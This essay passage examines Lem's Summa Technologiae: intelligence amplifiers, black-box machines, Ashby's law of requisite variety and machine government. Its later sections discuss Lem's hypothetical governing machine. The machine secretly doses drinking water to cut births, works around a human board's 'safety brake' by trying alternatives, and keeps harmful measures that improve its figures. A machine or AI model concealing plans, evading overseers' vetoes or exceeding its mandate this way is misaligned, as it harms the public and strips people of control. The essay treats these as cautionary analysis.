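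The comparison with a crane leaves it unclear whether the person or the machine would do the thinking. A crane needs a driver, which suggests a person who reasons better with the machine's help. But Lem goes on to describe a machine "cleverer" than its builder, which behaves like an intellect in its own right. His answer to the information barrier requires this second kind of machine, because the first would still need a scientist to operate it. Neither Lem nor Ashby says in these texts that the machine would design better machines, as I. J. Good did in 1965 when he predicted an "intelligence explosion".

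Lem thinks a designer could build the amplifier without first having a mathematical theory of it, by accepting a machine that nobody understands and judging it by its results. He does not expect the amplifier to come from better mathematics. Mathematics, he observes, was spreading into biology, psychology and even the study of poetry just as it began to fail in the most advanced field, the design of self-organising systems. He names three projects that had exposed the weakness: the amplifier, a control system for industry that could program itself, and a homeostat as complex as a human being. If a designer writes the amplifier's program in advance, he argues, the program limits the machine's intelligence. Lem thinks that building something cleverer than oneself only seems like lifting oneself by the hair with a hundred-kilo weight tied to one's feet because designers demand a mathematical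 theory before they start to build.

Lem illustrates this with a man who wants to jump over a ditch. A conventional engineer would not try until he had measured gravity and the strength of his own muscles and worked out what goes on in his cerebellum. Lem's "unorthodox technologist" simply jumps. In some sense his brain does all the mathematics that the jump requires, but he could not write it down, because other parts of the brain deal with symbols. Lem wants the amplifier to work in the same "naïve" way, turning a problem into a solution without formulating anything in between.

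Lem also describes an experiment with ciliates, single-celled animals that swim by beating tiny hairs. If powdered iron is added to their aquarium, the ciliates eat some of it with their food, and a magnetic field can then influence their movements. With the field as input and the movements as output, the experimenter has made a working system out of parts that nobody fully understands. Lem suggests that certain colloids, or chemical solutions with a current running through them, might also work. He admits that such trials had produced no breakthrough and that many cyberneticists disapproved of them.

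Lem says little about learning in these pages. He takes it up at the end of the chapter, in "Doubts and Antinomies". (He must have revised that section after the first edition, since it cites an article from 1966.) There he is interested in perceptrons, devices with an artificial retina and randomly connected imitation neurons, which learned to recognise letters and digits but could not yet recognise a face. They appealed to him because they "more or less" worked, although there was no general theory of how to tell such shapes apart.

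Perceptrons also show what is wrong with his argument about programs. A fairly simple algorithm, written in advance, controlled how they learned but did not contain what they learned. A program can therefore specify how a machine improves without fixing how good it becomes. The editor of a later reprint of Ashby's paper points out that computers do outplay their programmers, and that one beat the world backgammon champion while the book was in preparation. Lem was right that designers could go ahead without a complete theory, but they didn't have to give up mathematics to do so.

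The jumper can jump without a theory because evolution and a childhood spent running about have given him a nervous system that works. The builder of an amplifier has to find such a system first, so the example is less helpful than it seems. Brown writes that Lem was convinced machine intelligence "would be evolved, rather than designed", but this fits later parts of *Summa* better than the chapter on intellectronics. In that chapter, Lem says that nobody can seriously consider running a second evolution, which would take at least hundreds of thousands of years, and that he does not know how to begin.

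Lem gives neither a mechanism nor a date for the amplifier. He calls his approach "only a hypothetical possibility" and says the chances of anyone building the machine are "rather slim now", mainly because designers were busy with control systems for automatic factories. He guesses that cybernetics as a whole might need another hundred or even thousand years to catch up with evolution, but he uses this only to show that people would still be much quicker than nature.

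The intelligence amplifier did not exist when Lem wrote, and he was careful not to claim that it did. This protects him from a complaint that he quotes himself. In 1961 the American critic Mortimer Taube wrote that most thinking machines owed their "reality" to "a failure to use the subjunctive mood". According to Taube, enthusiasts would draw a flow chart for a program nobody had written, for a machine nobody had built, and then talk as if the machine existed. Lem replies that perceptrons do exist, and that computers played chess at an average level, which was better than he could play.

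### Is there one quantity to amplify?

An IQ of 10,000 has no clear meaning. Power has a zero and a unit, so one engine can be a hundred times as powerful as another, but IQ tests rank people against each other. On the usual modern scale, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average, where there is nobody to rank. An older method divided a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplied by 100. By that method, a ten-year-old with an IQ of 10,000 would have a mental age of 1,000.

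Ashby's bits are a better unit, because doubling the number of bits has a definite meaning. But they depend only on how many options there were, not on how hard it was to choose among them. Few people would call a machine intelligent for finding one punched card in a million, yet that is a selection of nearly 20 bits, more than the secretary makes with her directory.

Lem's own chapter contains evidence against treating intelligence as a single quantity. He notes that all human brains have about the same number of neurons, yet one person is a great arithmetician but a poor mathematician, another is a fine mathematician who struggles with sums, and a third composes music but can grasp only the basics of mathematics. He also says that a computer about a million times faster than a person at carrying out operations still lost at chess to good players, who saw the position as a whole. A machine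 might therefore multiply some abilities enormously and others hardly at all. This undermines the figure of 10,000, but the proposal doesn't depend on it. To help with the shortage of scientists, a machine would only have to be better than people at the parts of research that were slowing science down.

In "Doubts and Antinomies" Lem doubts that selection is enough for scientific discovery. He says Ashby's intelligence amplifier could choose among far more options than a person could, which would help someone deciding between known paths but not someone who first had to guess that a path exists, as with the idea of quantisation in physics. Ashby could reply that his random source produces every possibility, including that one, but it produces only strings of symbols the designer has supplied. The air in Ashby's example can be read as an equation only by someone who already has the notation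 and the code. If a discovery needs a new concept, the old symbols may still be able to express it, but perhaps only in strings too long for any search to reach. Lem concludes that the amplifier would not be even a first approximation to an automatic scientist. He thinks science needs a "gnostic machine", one that creates theories, but admits that he can't sketch it.

### Choosing and recognising the right answer

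In Ashby's design, people specify the conditions a solution must meet, and the machine stops when it receives information that they hold. This can go wrong in two ways. First, the information may be false. A machine connected to the unemployment figures would stop whether new jobs had brought them down or officials had changed how they count the unemployed. Second, the conditions may leave out something that matters. If the condition were fewer than ten violent crimes a week, a permanent curfew might well meet it. Any settings that steadied the homeostat's needles were acceptable, but people care how they live. The problem is hard to avoid because the amplification comes from leaving most of the choice to the machine. A shorter list of conditions saves people more work, but it also leaves the machine to settle more matters that nobody has considered.

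Even with a good criterion, people have to be able to tell when an answer meets it. Sometimes they can do this easily, even when the solver is cleverer than they are. Anyone can see that the man who lands on the far side of the ditch has solved his problem, and anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, however long it took to find them.

A theory of society would be harder to check. Lem imagines a machine that produces one as a system of equations with too many variables for anyone to keep in mind. He compares this to reading out the chemical text of a bacterium, which would take a person so long that the bacterium would divide hundreds of times before they finished. The machine could simplify its theory, as a physicist does for a popular audience, though each simplification would leave out part of it. Lem doubts that this would be enough. He recalls the tale of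 a king who finds everything a sage brings him too complicated, first a library carried by camels, then a hundred volumes on a mule, and then a few large books carried by a slave.

People might still test a theory they could not read by comparing its predictions with what happened. If it predicted next month's prices, enough correct forecasts would give them some reason to trust it. The test would work much less well for the decisions that worried Lem most, such as which research to drop, because the results might take fifty years to appear and nobody could repeat the experiment. Lem suggests using other machines as a check, but he sees that if two of them produced contradictory theories, people could not use either. Agreement would be more reassuring, though machines of similar design might well make the same mistake.

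## Machines that work without being understood

The intelligence amplifier would be a machine that nobody could explain. In "The Black Box", the next section of his chapter, Lem argues that industrial society has already moved partway towards such machines. People once understood both the purpose and the workings of a hammer or a bow. Now some people operate machines, others merely use them, and only a few understand the design. Society as a whole still has the knowledge because someone understands each device, even though no one person understands them all. Lem thinks cybernetics could end this by producing regulators for factories, transport or the treatment of illness that nobody would understand, including their designers.

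Lem goes further than Ashby, who expected the investigator of a black box to find a rule linking its inputs to its outputs. According to Lem, engineers could still write down such a rule for the simple black boxes of the 1960s. The designer of a later one might know only that it did its job. Lem says this will happen mainly "because it will not be necessary" to know more, but a few pages later he writes that no one *can* know the algorithm of a larger black box. The difference matters because, if the knowledge is merely unnecessary, people can still get it when a machine starts to worry them.

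### Bridges, centipedes and chess players

Lem says that an engineer builds a bridge twice, first on paper and then in reality. He calls the plan on paper an **algorithm**, a set of instructions that specifies every step in advance. A mathematician's algorithm never fails, but an engineer's can, because the bridge may have to bear forces the designer did not consider. Even so, anyone who has the algorithm can follow the process from stage to stage. Lem claims that nobody can program a black box in this way, because very complex systems have no algorithm. A society, for example, may act differently the second time it faces the same situation.

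This confuses randomness in a machine with ignorance of how it works. A machine that tosses coins may follow instructions that anyone can read. In his fifth chapter, Lem imagines a machine with many keys and lights that can look chaotic even though nothing in it is random. Pressing a certain key turns on light T, pressing it again turns on W, then D, then Q, and the sequence returns to T only on the millionth press. At one press a second, that takes eleven and a half days, and an observer who gave up sooner would conclude that the machine followed no rule.

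In "Doubts and Antinomies", Lem comes close to withdrawing the claim. He says that whether a machine has an algorithm depends on whether the word covers instructions that change through feedback as the machine runs. A machine might follow fixed steps, search by trial and error until it found the best value of something, and then return to fixed steps. He thinks the choice is partly arbitrary, like calling a virus alive or dead. A more useful distinction is whether the maker wrote down how to do the job or only how to get better at it. Perceptrons, which Brown calls forerunners of today's neural networks, are an example of the second kind.

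Lem uses living things as proof that skill is possible without explicit knowledge. He retells a story about a centipede, which his translator traces to a children's rhyme by Jan Brzechwa. Someone asks the centipede how it remembers which leg to lift after the eighty-ninth. It stops to think, can no longer walk, and dies of hunger. People are also black boxes to themselves, like the man who jumps over the ditch. Lem explains this by natural selection. Thinking helped our ancestors survive, but knowing how they thought would not have, so that knowledge did not evolve.

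Lem also describes an experiment on chess players by the Russian researcher Tichomirov. Earlier investigators had asked players to think aloud, but most of the search for a move took place below the level of speech. Tichomirov recorded their eye movements instead. The eyes covered only a small part of the board after an expected move and much more of it after a surprising one. Before an idea that seemed to come from nowhere, the eyes made a burst of very fast movements that the player did not notice. The experiment supports Lem's low opinion of introspection, but it also means that an outsider with the right instrument can learn something about a skill that its owner cannot describe.

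### Two ways to keep a tank warm

A small example shows what the user of a black box gives up. Suppose a factory needs to keep a tank of water at 60°C in a room whose temperature varies. A regulator reads the room temperature and sets the heater's power.

An engineer would start from the physics. The tank loses heat in proportion to the difference between its own temperature and the room's. She runs the heater at 1,000 watts, finds that the tank settles 20°C above the room, and concludes that it loses 50 watts per degree. To hold it at 60°C in a room at *R* degrees, the heater must supply

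*P* = 50 × (60 − *R*) watts,

which comes to 2,000 watts in a room at 20°C. She builds a regulator that follows this formula.

Her colleague has no formula. He takes a box with adjustable connections between the thermometer and the heater, changes the connections at random, and keeps any change that brings the tank closer to 60°C. After a year, in which the room has stayed between 15°C and 25°C, the box holds the tank steady. He trains a second box alongside it, and it works equally well. Unknown to him, the first box, A, has come to follow the engineer's formula. The second, B, follows it too, but never supplies more than 2,250 watts, the most the tank needed all year.

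| Room | Power needed | Tank with box A | Tank with box B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25°C | 1,750 W | 60°C | 60°C |
| 20°C | 2,000 W | 60°C | 60°C |
| 15°C | 2,250 W | 60°C | 60°C |
| 5°C | 2,750 W | 60°C | 50°C |
| 0°C | 3,000 W | 60°C | 45°C |

Nobody could tell the boxes apart by looking at a year of their records. Their owner knows that each has worked in rooms between 15°C and 25°C, and can reasonably expect them to keep working there. He does not know why they work or what they will do in a hard frost. The engineer can calculate what the tank needs at 0°C without waiting for winter, and if her regulator went wrong, she would know where to look for the fault. The owner of box B could only retrain it, then check that the new settings had not spoiled something that used to work.

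Her formula can also fail. If someone leaves a window open and the draught raises the heat loss to 60 watts per degree, 2,000 watts will keep the tank at only about 53°C in a 20°C room. Like Lem's bridge designer, the engineer has left something out. But she has written her assumption down, so anyone who finds the water too cool can check it.

The owner could test his boxes in a cold store, which is easy when each has only one thermometer. But a regulator with ten inputs, each with ten possible readings, has ten billion combinations, and trying one a second would take more than 300 years. A good record may also rest on coincidence. Lem remarks that stars appear every evening when he starts to make scrambled eggs. Similarly, a box with a light sensor might learn to turn up the heat whenever the lights went out, because the building cools at night. It would do well until somebody worked late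 with the lights on, when it would fail to turn up the heat.

### Acting without a theory

Lem had brains and economies in mind, which are harder to describe with an equation than a tank is. In his fifth chapter, he borrows Ashby's distinction between simple machines, such as a pendulum or an orbiting planet, and complex ones, such as an organism or a society. Whether something counts as simple depends partly on what people want to know about it. A hanged man is a simple machine to someone who only wants to predict how he will swing, because the angle and the velocity are enough. A living man is far more complex. A full description of the nerve impulses in one sneeze would fill a book so large that a crane would have to lift the cover. Lem also imagines a scientist who tries to predict the behaviour of a bank clerk, his aunt and her lodger from their molecules, about 10²⁵ in each person.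 Just establishing the molecules' starting positions would take about fifteen billion years.

Lem concludes that people should stop trying to describe such systems and learn to make them. This conclusion is hasty, because a rough theory that leaves out nearly everything can still explain why an event happened and give some idea of when it will happen again. For example, knowing that there is pepper in the air is usually enough to predict a sneeze, without knowing every nerve impulse involved.

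In "The Silence of the Designer", Lem recommends an attitude he calls "active silence". His Designer refuses to argue about what things really are, and drops any question that no experiment could ever settle. For example, some people find a certain chemical bitter and others, who lack a particular gene, find it tasteless. The Designer will study the difference between the two groups but sees no sense in asking whether the chemical is "really" bitter.

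Lem says the Designer is no narrow pragmatist, though he can sound like a man who would happily use box B. The Designer has studied his bricks thoroughly, and cannot describe only how they look when nobody is there to see them. He gives up metaphysical questions but still has to answer engineering ones. An experiment can easily settle how a regulator behaves in a cold room, so by his own rule he ought to find out.

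The next section, "Methodological Madness", offers better support for building without a theory. Lem compares mathematics to a mad tailor who makes clothes without knowing who will wear them. Some would fit an octopus, others a tree or a centaur, and most would fit nothing. The tailor cares only that each garment is consistent. Physicists search his warehouse for something that fits the world, as Heisenberg did when he found a use for matrix calculus in quantum mechanics.

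Lem thinks that a theory can predict how a process will end even if its intermediate steps match nothing in nature. Similarly, when a hunter shoots a flying bird, the paths of the bullet and the bird share only the point where they meet. He compares such a theory to a ladder against a mountain. It makes sense to ask whether the ladder is good for climbing, but not whether it is true or which part of the mountain each rung represents. If physicists accept such theories, they can hardly reject a machine merely because its inner steps mean nothing to them.

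But a theory covers a whole class of cases, which a trained machine can't do. Lem asks whether anything can contain more information than the phenomenon it deals with, without being a copy of it, and answers, "Absolutely: a scientific theory." Physicists have drawn predictions from their theories that nobody had put into them. The engineer can use her formula for a different tank after measuring one number, while her colleague would have to start training again.

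### Imitology

Lem hoped that **imitology** would let people copy nature without a full theory of it. A perfect imitologist could repeat anything that happens in nature, and could also make things that nature permits but has never produced. Lem counts ordinary machines among these things. The laws of physics would allow a herd of elephants and giraffes to tread the shape of a car into clay, and a volcano to fill the mould with molten ore. This is very improbable, but imitology would make such events likely.

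Lem's imitologist can get nature's results without copying its methods. To shake the ground, he can set off TNT instead of building a volcano, and he can synthesise penicillin from simple substances without growing mould. In Lem's most extreme example, chemists would write down the chromosomes of a human egg in chemical symbols, synthesise new chromosomes from the text, and let them develop. They would get a human brain through what he calls a "side entrance", without retracing the evolution that led to it.

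Copying a brain would not require knowing how it works. But Lem also suggests that parents could order musical or mathematical talent for a child, and for this he assumes "comprehensive knowledge" of the genetic code. A person can photocopy a page in a language they don't read, but can't correct it. Imitology therefore helps most when nature has already made something that does the job, whereas an intelligence amplifier would have to surpass every natural brain.

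Copying also explains very little. A painter cannot say what happens in his brain while he paints. The best possible model of him would be a twin brother who painted just as well, but Lem says people would learn more from a machine that painted very badly. Better imitation can even make a model's internal structure less like the original's. To make an electric brain behave more like a living one, an engineer might add separate memory banks and a generator of random signals, although a living brain has neither.

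Lem concedes that nobody can stop a black box at each stage of a decision, ask what the consequences will be and expect an answer, though he adds that a human manager often doesn't know them either. The machine cannot warn people that it is doing harm, because nothing inside it has to represent that harm, and its designer cannot see the danger by looking inside. Lem also argues that people will not always be able to follow a cleverer machine as pupils follow a mathematics teacher who explains Euclid. The teacher did not invent geometry, whereas the machine would be producing its own theories in a language its pupils had yet to learn.

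In return, people would get machines for work that nobody could have planned. Lem argues that only a very complex regulator can control a very complex system, a loose version of what Ashby called the law of requisite variety. If nobody can write the equations for the system, engineers can't use them to build the regulator, so Lem would look for it in biochemistry, living cells or the molecular engineering of solids. He declares that "we are halfway there!" because people know what they want and nature has proved it possible. This is optimistic, since he has just admitted that he does not know how to begin.

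People could recover some of the loss by adding a simple safeguard they understand to a device they don't. An alarm that rang when the tank cooled below 55°C would catch box B's failure, whatever the cause. This works when people know in advance what failure looks like and can act in time.

### Trusting a brain and trusting a machine

Lem makes the black box seem less strange by pointing out that everybody relies on a brain that nobody fully understands. He also raises an objection, that nature took billions of years of trial and error to produce the brain. He treats this as a difficulty for the builder, but it is at least as serious for the user. Over that time, hunger, cold and predators tested the nervous systems of enormous numbers of animals, and those with bad ones left few descendants, whereas a new machine might have had only a few years of trials.

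Even a record that long covers only the conditions the animals met. On Earth, Lem notes, the human body regulates the balance of calcium between bone and blood by itself. In weightlessness, calcium washes out of the bones into the blood, and people have to intervene. The body has been tested for vastly longer than box B, but it fails in weightlessness much as box B does in the cold.

People also trust other brains because they have a similar one. A bus passenger who knows no neurology knows that drivers get tired, want to get home alive and will try to brake for a child. The passenger can also talk to the driver, though people's accounts of their own thinking may be as unreliable as those of the chess players. But Lem insists that thinking machines would not resemble people, which is why he dismisses the electronic Antichrist. If he is right, users cannot predict what such a machine will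 do by imagining themselves in its place, and can judge it only by its record.

Yeast, which is nothing like a person, may be a fairer comparison than the brain. Brewers used it for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive, and they trusted it because it had worked before. They could not explain why some batches went sour until Louis Pasteur traced such failures to other microbes in the 1870s. Lem could fairly cite yeast as a case where use came long before understanding, though the stakes were low because a brewer whose batch failed lost only the beer.

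## Government by self-balancing machines

In "The Morality of Homeostats", "The Dangers of Electrocracy" and "Cybernetics and Sociology", Lem next asks whether machines that nobody understands could run a company, and then a whole country. He calls rule over a society by machines **electrocracy**. A French friar had written about the idea in a newspaper in 1948, and Lem had already taken it up himself in *Dialogues*.

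### Dubarle's governing machine

On 28 December 1948, a few weeks after Wiener's *Cybernetics* appeared, *Le Monde* published Dominique Dubarle's article about it, "Towards the governing machine". Dubarle was a Dominican and, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*, a philosopher trained in mathematical logic. Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010) describes the machine as a dystopia from the birth of computing. Pièces et main d’œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet against computerised control of public life, reprints the whole article.

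Dubarle begins with the new American calculators. They could work out the path of a shell in thirty seconds, before the shell itself would have landed, while a skilled person needed at least two days. He then imagines machines that run a postal cheque office or a bank. A more ambitious machine would collect information on production and markets and work out how things were likely to develop, given the average psychology of the population and the measures that could be taken. (Wiener's English version has "the quantities which it is possible to measure" here, which makes the machine sound like a mere forecaster. The French more naturally means that it would compare policies.)

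A state might extend this to all its political decisions. Dubarle borrows from John von Neumann's theory of games, in which each player chooses a strategy based on what the others may do. The State would be the shrewdest player in every field and the only one to coordinate the rest. Anyone who played against it would have to choose between ruin and cooperation with the plan, and the State would not need violence. For example, if a merchant held back grain to raise the price, the State would have foreseen this and released its own stocks.

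Dubarle thought such a machine was still some way off. It would have to process an enormous amount of information, and people change the rules of the game while they play, partly because they react to the results. The Gallup poll had just failed to predict President Truman's re-election. He thought the predictions could become stable under only two conditions. Most people might remain unaware of what was going on, while better-informed players exploited their ignorance and perhaps acted to prolong it. Alternatively, people might willingly leave their decisions to a few privileged leaders. Dubarle feared a world state in which the "statistical happiness of the masses" depended on deliberate injustice.

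Wiener quoted the article at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* but disagreed about the danger. He considered the machine far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He was more afraid that a group of people would use such machines to control everyone else, or that leaders would govern by methods as narrow as if a machine had devised them. He thought both sides in the Cold War were already doing this when they applied game theory to policy. He believed human variety protected people for the time being, because no machine could take it into account.

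In the same chapter, Wiener warns that machines can do harm even when nobody intends it. A machine that cannot learn, he writes, is like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants a father's wish for money through compensation for his son's death. A machine that can learn is like a genie let out of a bottle, because nothing obliges it to make the decisions its owners would have made. Lem's ruling machine learns, so the second comparison applies to it.

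### Society as a feedback system

The long subtitle of the 1957 edition of *Dialogues* lists "machines for governing" among the book's subjects. Lem later said, as quoted in Penguin Random House's *Dialogues*, that it testified to the "almost limitless cognitive optimism" he had felt on discovering cybernetics. In the seventh and longest dialogue, which Majewski summarises in detail, Philonous argues that a society resembles an electronic brain more than a living organism. He judges economic systems largely by how long they take to respond to a change.

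This delay can make output swing even when demand is steady. Suppose a shoe factory makes 100,000 pairs a month, and demand rises to 120,000 and stays there. Each month, a planner changes output by the whole shortfall or surplus in the latest report. If the report covers the month that has just ended, output rises to 120,000 and stays there. If reports arrive a month late, the planner keeps correcting a shortage that is already over, and output repeatedly cycles through 100, 120, 140, 140, 120 and 100 thousand pairs. If they arrive two months late, the swings grow, with output climbing to 160,000, falling to 40,000 and then climbing to 260,000. The planner could prevent these growing swings by correcting only a quarter of the gap each month, but would then be slower to end a real shortage.

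Lem found damaging delays in both of the economic systems he knew. Under capitalism, supply takes time to follow demand, which contributes to booms and slumps, crises that Hylas calls the epilepsy of capitalism. Under socialism, news has to travel from the edge of the system to the centre, and orders back again. Decisions tend to "flee up" until those in power have more to regulate than they can take in. They then expand the central management, which makes the path longer. Lem compares this to an organism that has to control its heartbeat, breathing and blood chemistry consciously, and can do nothing else.

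Lem names no country, but Polish readers in 1957 would have recognised their own. Majewski says that critics have mostly read *Dialogues* as an attack on central planning, with the first six dialogues as camouflage. He finds this too narrow because he doubts that Lem wrote the whole book to smuggle in one chapter.

For the second edition, Lem added an essay on what Barnes & Noble calls the "sociopathology of governing". It describes managers who receive a plan that is physically impossible to fulfil, so they have to choose which part to carry out, and they choose on the basis of personal connections. The managers are officially partners, but they compete as they would in a market, except that here competition is illegal. Lem did not consider these informal arrangements a spontaneous repair, because the central authority loses sight of what is really happening and the economy drifts unpredictably.

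A society can survive a bad regulator for a long time. Lem points out that an animal population lasts only if it reaches a balance, whereas a state can hold an unbalanced society together by force until a revolt breaks out. According to the eighth dialogue, this force reduces the range of things people can do. Even so, Lem ended the book confident that science could design a better society.

### How many responses a regulator needs

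A regulator of society would have the same basic parts as the regulator that keeps a tank warm. It would measure quantities such as prices, employment and births, and compare them with the limits it was meant to maintain. It might act through taxes, laws and orders to factories. Lem's ruling machine would also learn by trial and error, looking for connections among millions of social facts and using any that helped to restore the balance.

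Ashby's **law of requisite variety** sets a minimum on how many different actions a regulator needs. Suppose that a given action never produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. If there are *D* possible disturbances and *R* possible actions, the regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below

*D* / *R*.

To get the same outcome every time, it needs at least as many actions as there are disturbances.

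In a hypothetical district, the harvest may be anything from 4,000 tonnes too small to 4,000 tonnes too large, in steps of 1,000, which makes nine possible disturbances. The grain store's manager can give three orders: release 3,000 tonnes, do nothing, or buy 3,000 tonnes.

| Harvest compared with need | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000, 3,000 or 2,000 tonnes short | Release 3,000 | 1,000 short, exact, or 1,000 over |
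| 1,000 short, exact, or 1,000 over | Do nothing | 1,000 short, exact, or 1,000 over |
| 2,000, 3,000 or 4,000 tonnes over | Buy 3,000 | 1,000 short, exact, or 1,000 over |

Nine disturbances divided by three orders leaves three outcomes, and no cleverness on the manager's part can reduce them to one. With nine orders, the supply could be exact every year. (If people don't mind an error of 1,000 tonnes, three orders are enough.)

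Twenty such districts have 9²⁰ possible patterns of harvests, or about 12 billion billion. Twenty local managers, each choosing from nine possible orders, can deal with all of them because nobody has to consider the whole pattern. A central office that decides for every district has to tell the patterns apart, which takes about 63 bits of information per harvest. If its reports and orders can carry only 30 bits, at least 33 bits of variation will remain in the districts' food supplies. This example puts a version of Lem's complaint about central planning into numbers.

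Local managers are enough only if their districts do not affect each other. If one district's purchases raise the price in the next, or expensive bread leads to strikes, the right order depends on what is happening elsewhere. A society is full of such connections, and Lem concluded that its regulator would have to be too complex for anyone to describe. Even a regulator with enough possible actions could fail, because it must also pick the right one.

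An easier way to satisfy Ashby's law is to reduce the number of disturbances. If a government forbids people to strike, move house or change jobs, it has fewer events to respond to. The population's unawareness in Dubarle's account and the use of force in Lem's eighth dialogue both have this effect. If stability is the only measure of success, a more docile population counts as an improvement.

### A steel mill without religion

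"The Morality of Homeostats" begins with a single company. Lem compares morality to geometry, since people deduce both from axioms and could have chosen different ones. He mentions societies that killed disabled infants and others that honoured temple prostitutes. A machine's axioms are whatever its designers build in, so a designer who thinks he is solving an engineering problem is also making moral choices.

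Lem's example is a proposal by Stafford Beer, a British pioneer of cybernetics in business (whom Lem takes for an American). Beer wanted to give a steel mill a "brain" that would respond to changes in the price of coal and ore, the cost of labour and the demand for steel. Like Ashby's homeostat, the mill would reorganise itself whenever something upset its balance. Some experts objected that the design lacked "religion". Beer had modelled it on a living organism, whose only measure of success is survival. Lem asks whether the mill would therefore have the right to devour its competitors. He also asks whether it should turn itself into a plastics factory if the world stopped needing steel, and whether it would do so for profit or for the good of society.

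Beer answered that a board of owners would make the general decisions and the mill's brain would carry them out. Lem thinks this only appears to solve the problem. The brain would still dismiss workers or cut their pay when the mill's efficiency required it. The mill would no longer regulate itself if the brain had to consult a manager about every decision that might hurt somebody, but without such consultation its actions would affect people in ways its designers had not foreseen. For example, one mill might do its job so well that it bankrupted all the others and brought down the national economy.

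The designers could build labour laws into the program to protect the workers, but the mill might then do more harm to its competitors or to steelmakers abroad. Lem also says that a mill designed to consider everyone's interests would produce less efficiently. In a competitive market, it would presumably lose to a mill that considered only its own interests. Careful owners therefore could not solve the problem by themselves, and Lem turns to a machine that would govern all the others.

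### From the drinking water to the dentist

This higher regulator would require the machines that ran individual companies to obey labour law, treat competitors fairly and help to abolish unemployment. Lem expects trouble from the start, because no machine could foresee all the consequences of its decisions. The regulator would have to learn from its mistakes, and it might lead the country into several terrible crises before it learned how to get out of them. Its instructions might also conflict, for example if it had to automate production and reduce unemployment without any money for retraining.

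Suppose the machine eventually brings the economy into balance. It then calculates that the population is growing too fast and that living standards will start to fall, next year or in thirty years. It also receives information about a chemical that is harmless to health but leaves women able to conceive on only a few days a year, instead of more than a hundred. The machine decides to add the chemical to the drinking water. It must do so secretly, since people who knew would drink from rivers and wells. Lem calls this secret rule "cryptocracy".

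To try to prevent this, the designers in Lem's example require the machine to publish every change it plans, and they give a human advisory board a "safety brake" to block any of them. The board blocks the plan for the drinking water. Lem doubts that the brake would usually work so well, because few cases would be so clear. If the board used it too often, the machine would no longer be regulating anything and society would fall into chaos. Whose interests the board would represent is also uncertain. Lem points to President Kennedy's proposals for health care and pensions, which he says had recently met with such a brake in the United States.

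After several refusals, the machine would look for another way to reduce births. It might encourage late marriage or make small families financially attractive. If that failed, it might find a much less direct method. Lem imagines a medicine that prevents tooth decay but also causes a genetic mutation. The mutation affects fertility only when combined with another, which is caused by a popular baldness remedy. The machine has no information about genes. It finds only that births fall where people use the tooth medicine, so it promotes the medicine.

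This time the machine reports the correlation to the board, whose scientists test the medicine on animals and find no effect on fertility, because animals do not take anything for baldness. The board approves, and after some time the two mutations become common enough to meet often. Requiring the machine to announce its plans does not help here, since nobody knows the fact that people would need to hear.

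The details are not very convincing. Births might fall where people use the medicine only because richer families buy more medicine and have fewer children. Promoting it would then achieve nothing, and the machine would have to try something else. The mutations are also recessive, so they would take generations to spread, and it is hard to see how the machine could detect their effect early enough to use it. But a simpler example would make the same point. A machine that keeps whatever improves its figures may keep a harmful measure as readily as a harmless one if the harm does not appear in the figures it receives.

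Lem ends by warning that a century of prosperity might have harmful side effects. Every sixth child might grow a short tail, or the general level of intelligence might fall, because intelligent people are harder to regulate. The tail is a joke, but the fall in intelligence follows from the law of requisite variety, since a regulator can keep its balance more easily if the people it regulates do fewer unexpected things.

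### Four failures without ill will

Lem's examples contain several different failures, and a cure for one may leave the others untouched.

The trouble with the steel mill comes from a badly chosen target. Its designers told it to survive and left out the people who depend on it. The mill can do harm without any ill will if its designers are careless. Wiener later gave a general warning, in 1960, about the purposes people put into machines. Lem notes that even a good target can go out of date, because it may match what society wants at first and conflict with it later as people change their minds.

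Unforeseen side effects can occur even when everyone agrees on the target. Nobody in Lem's story objects to good teeth or a high standard of living. The harm comes from a biological connection that neither the machine nor the board knows about. A longer trial on people might have revealed it, but better intentions would not have.

The machine can decide to conceal its plan for the drinking water just by comparing two forecasts, though this concealment looks more like malice. Births stay high if it announces the plan, because people avoid the water, but fall if it keeps quiet. A machine that chooses by results will therefore choose secrecy, just as it chooses one chemical over another. It does need a fairly good model of how people react, which the machine that promotes the tooth medicine doesn't need. Dubarle had reached a similar conclusion in 1948, when he made the ignorance of the masses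 one of the two conditions for stable prediction.

**The board gradually loses any way to object.** It still has its brake after the first refusal, and the machine does not attack that brake. The machine treats the refusal as another obstacle and keeps searching until it finds a measure the board does not stop. Meanwhile, the country comes to depend on the machine, so using the brake becomes more harmful.

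*Memoirs Found in a Bathtub* (Rothfork, 1984), an essay on Lem's novel of the same name, describes what these cases share. A cybernetic system has a goal but no fixed means of reaching it, and it may try any that are available. People who watch a complex system do this easily imagine intentions behind it. Lem agrees, and insists that his regulator is no "electronic Satan". But Wiener's worry remains, because a government with bad intentions could choose the goal and let the machine find the means.

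### Should people accept such a ruler?

Lem concludes that government by machine is "possible yet undesirable", and "Cybernetics and Sociology" gives several reasons for this. The verdict is odd for a writer whom Kołakowski would soon accuse of believing that technology could solve every human problem.

A regulator can choose only among the states that a system allows. Evolution can make animals larger or more agile, but it cannot make a whale as agile as a flea. If the owners of an economy declare that private property is untouchable, the regulator has fewer options and may be able to keep order only by force. Lem compares the result to a collapsing building held together with iron clamps. His example is a capitalist economy, and he imagines how Beer's board would react if the mill's brain recommended nationalisation. The argument applies equally to a socialist economy in which the party's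 control is untouchable, as readers of *Dialogues* could have inferred.

Lem also thinks that people want more information than a regulator needs to give them. A machine part needs only the information required for its job, but people want to know what is happening to their society as a whole and to decide what it should aim for. They might prefer to explore space or to redesign the human body, and no measure of stability can settle that choice. They can also replace their whole political system, which a regulator built to preserve that system would treat as a disturbance.

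Lem still thinks machines could solve particular economic and administrative problems, and that sociologists could use them to model society and test ideas before applying them. But he writes that the decision and the plan of action "should always remain in human hands".

The line is hard to draw where Lem wants it, because running a steel mill is a particular economic problem, and he has just argued that a few machines doing that could wreck a country. Leaving the decision to people does not help much if they cannot check the model behind it. A minister who always signs what the machine recommends keeps only the formal power to decide, which is close to what recent writers call gradual disempowerment.

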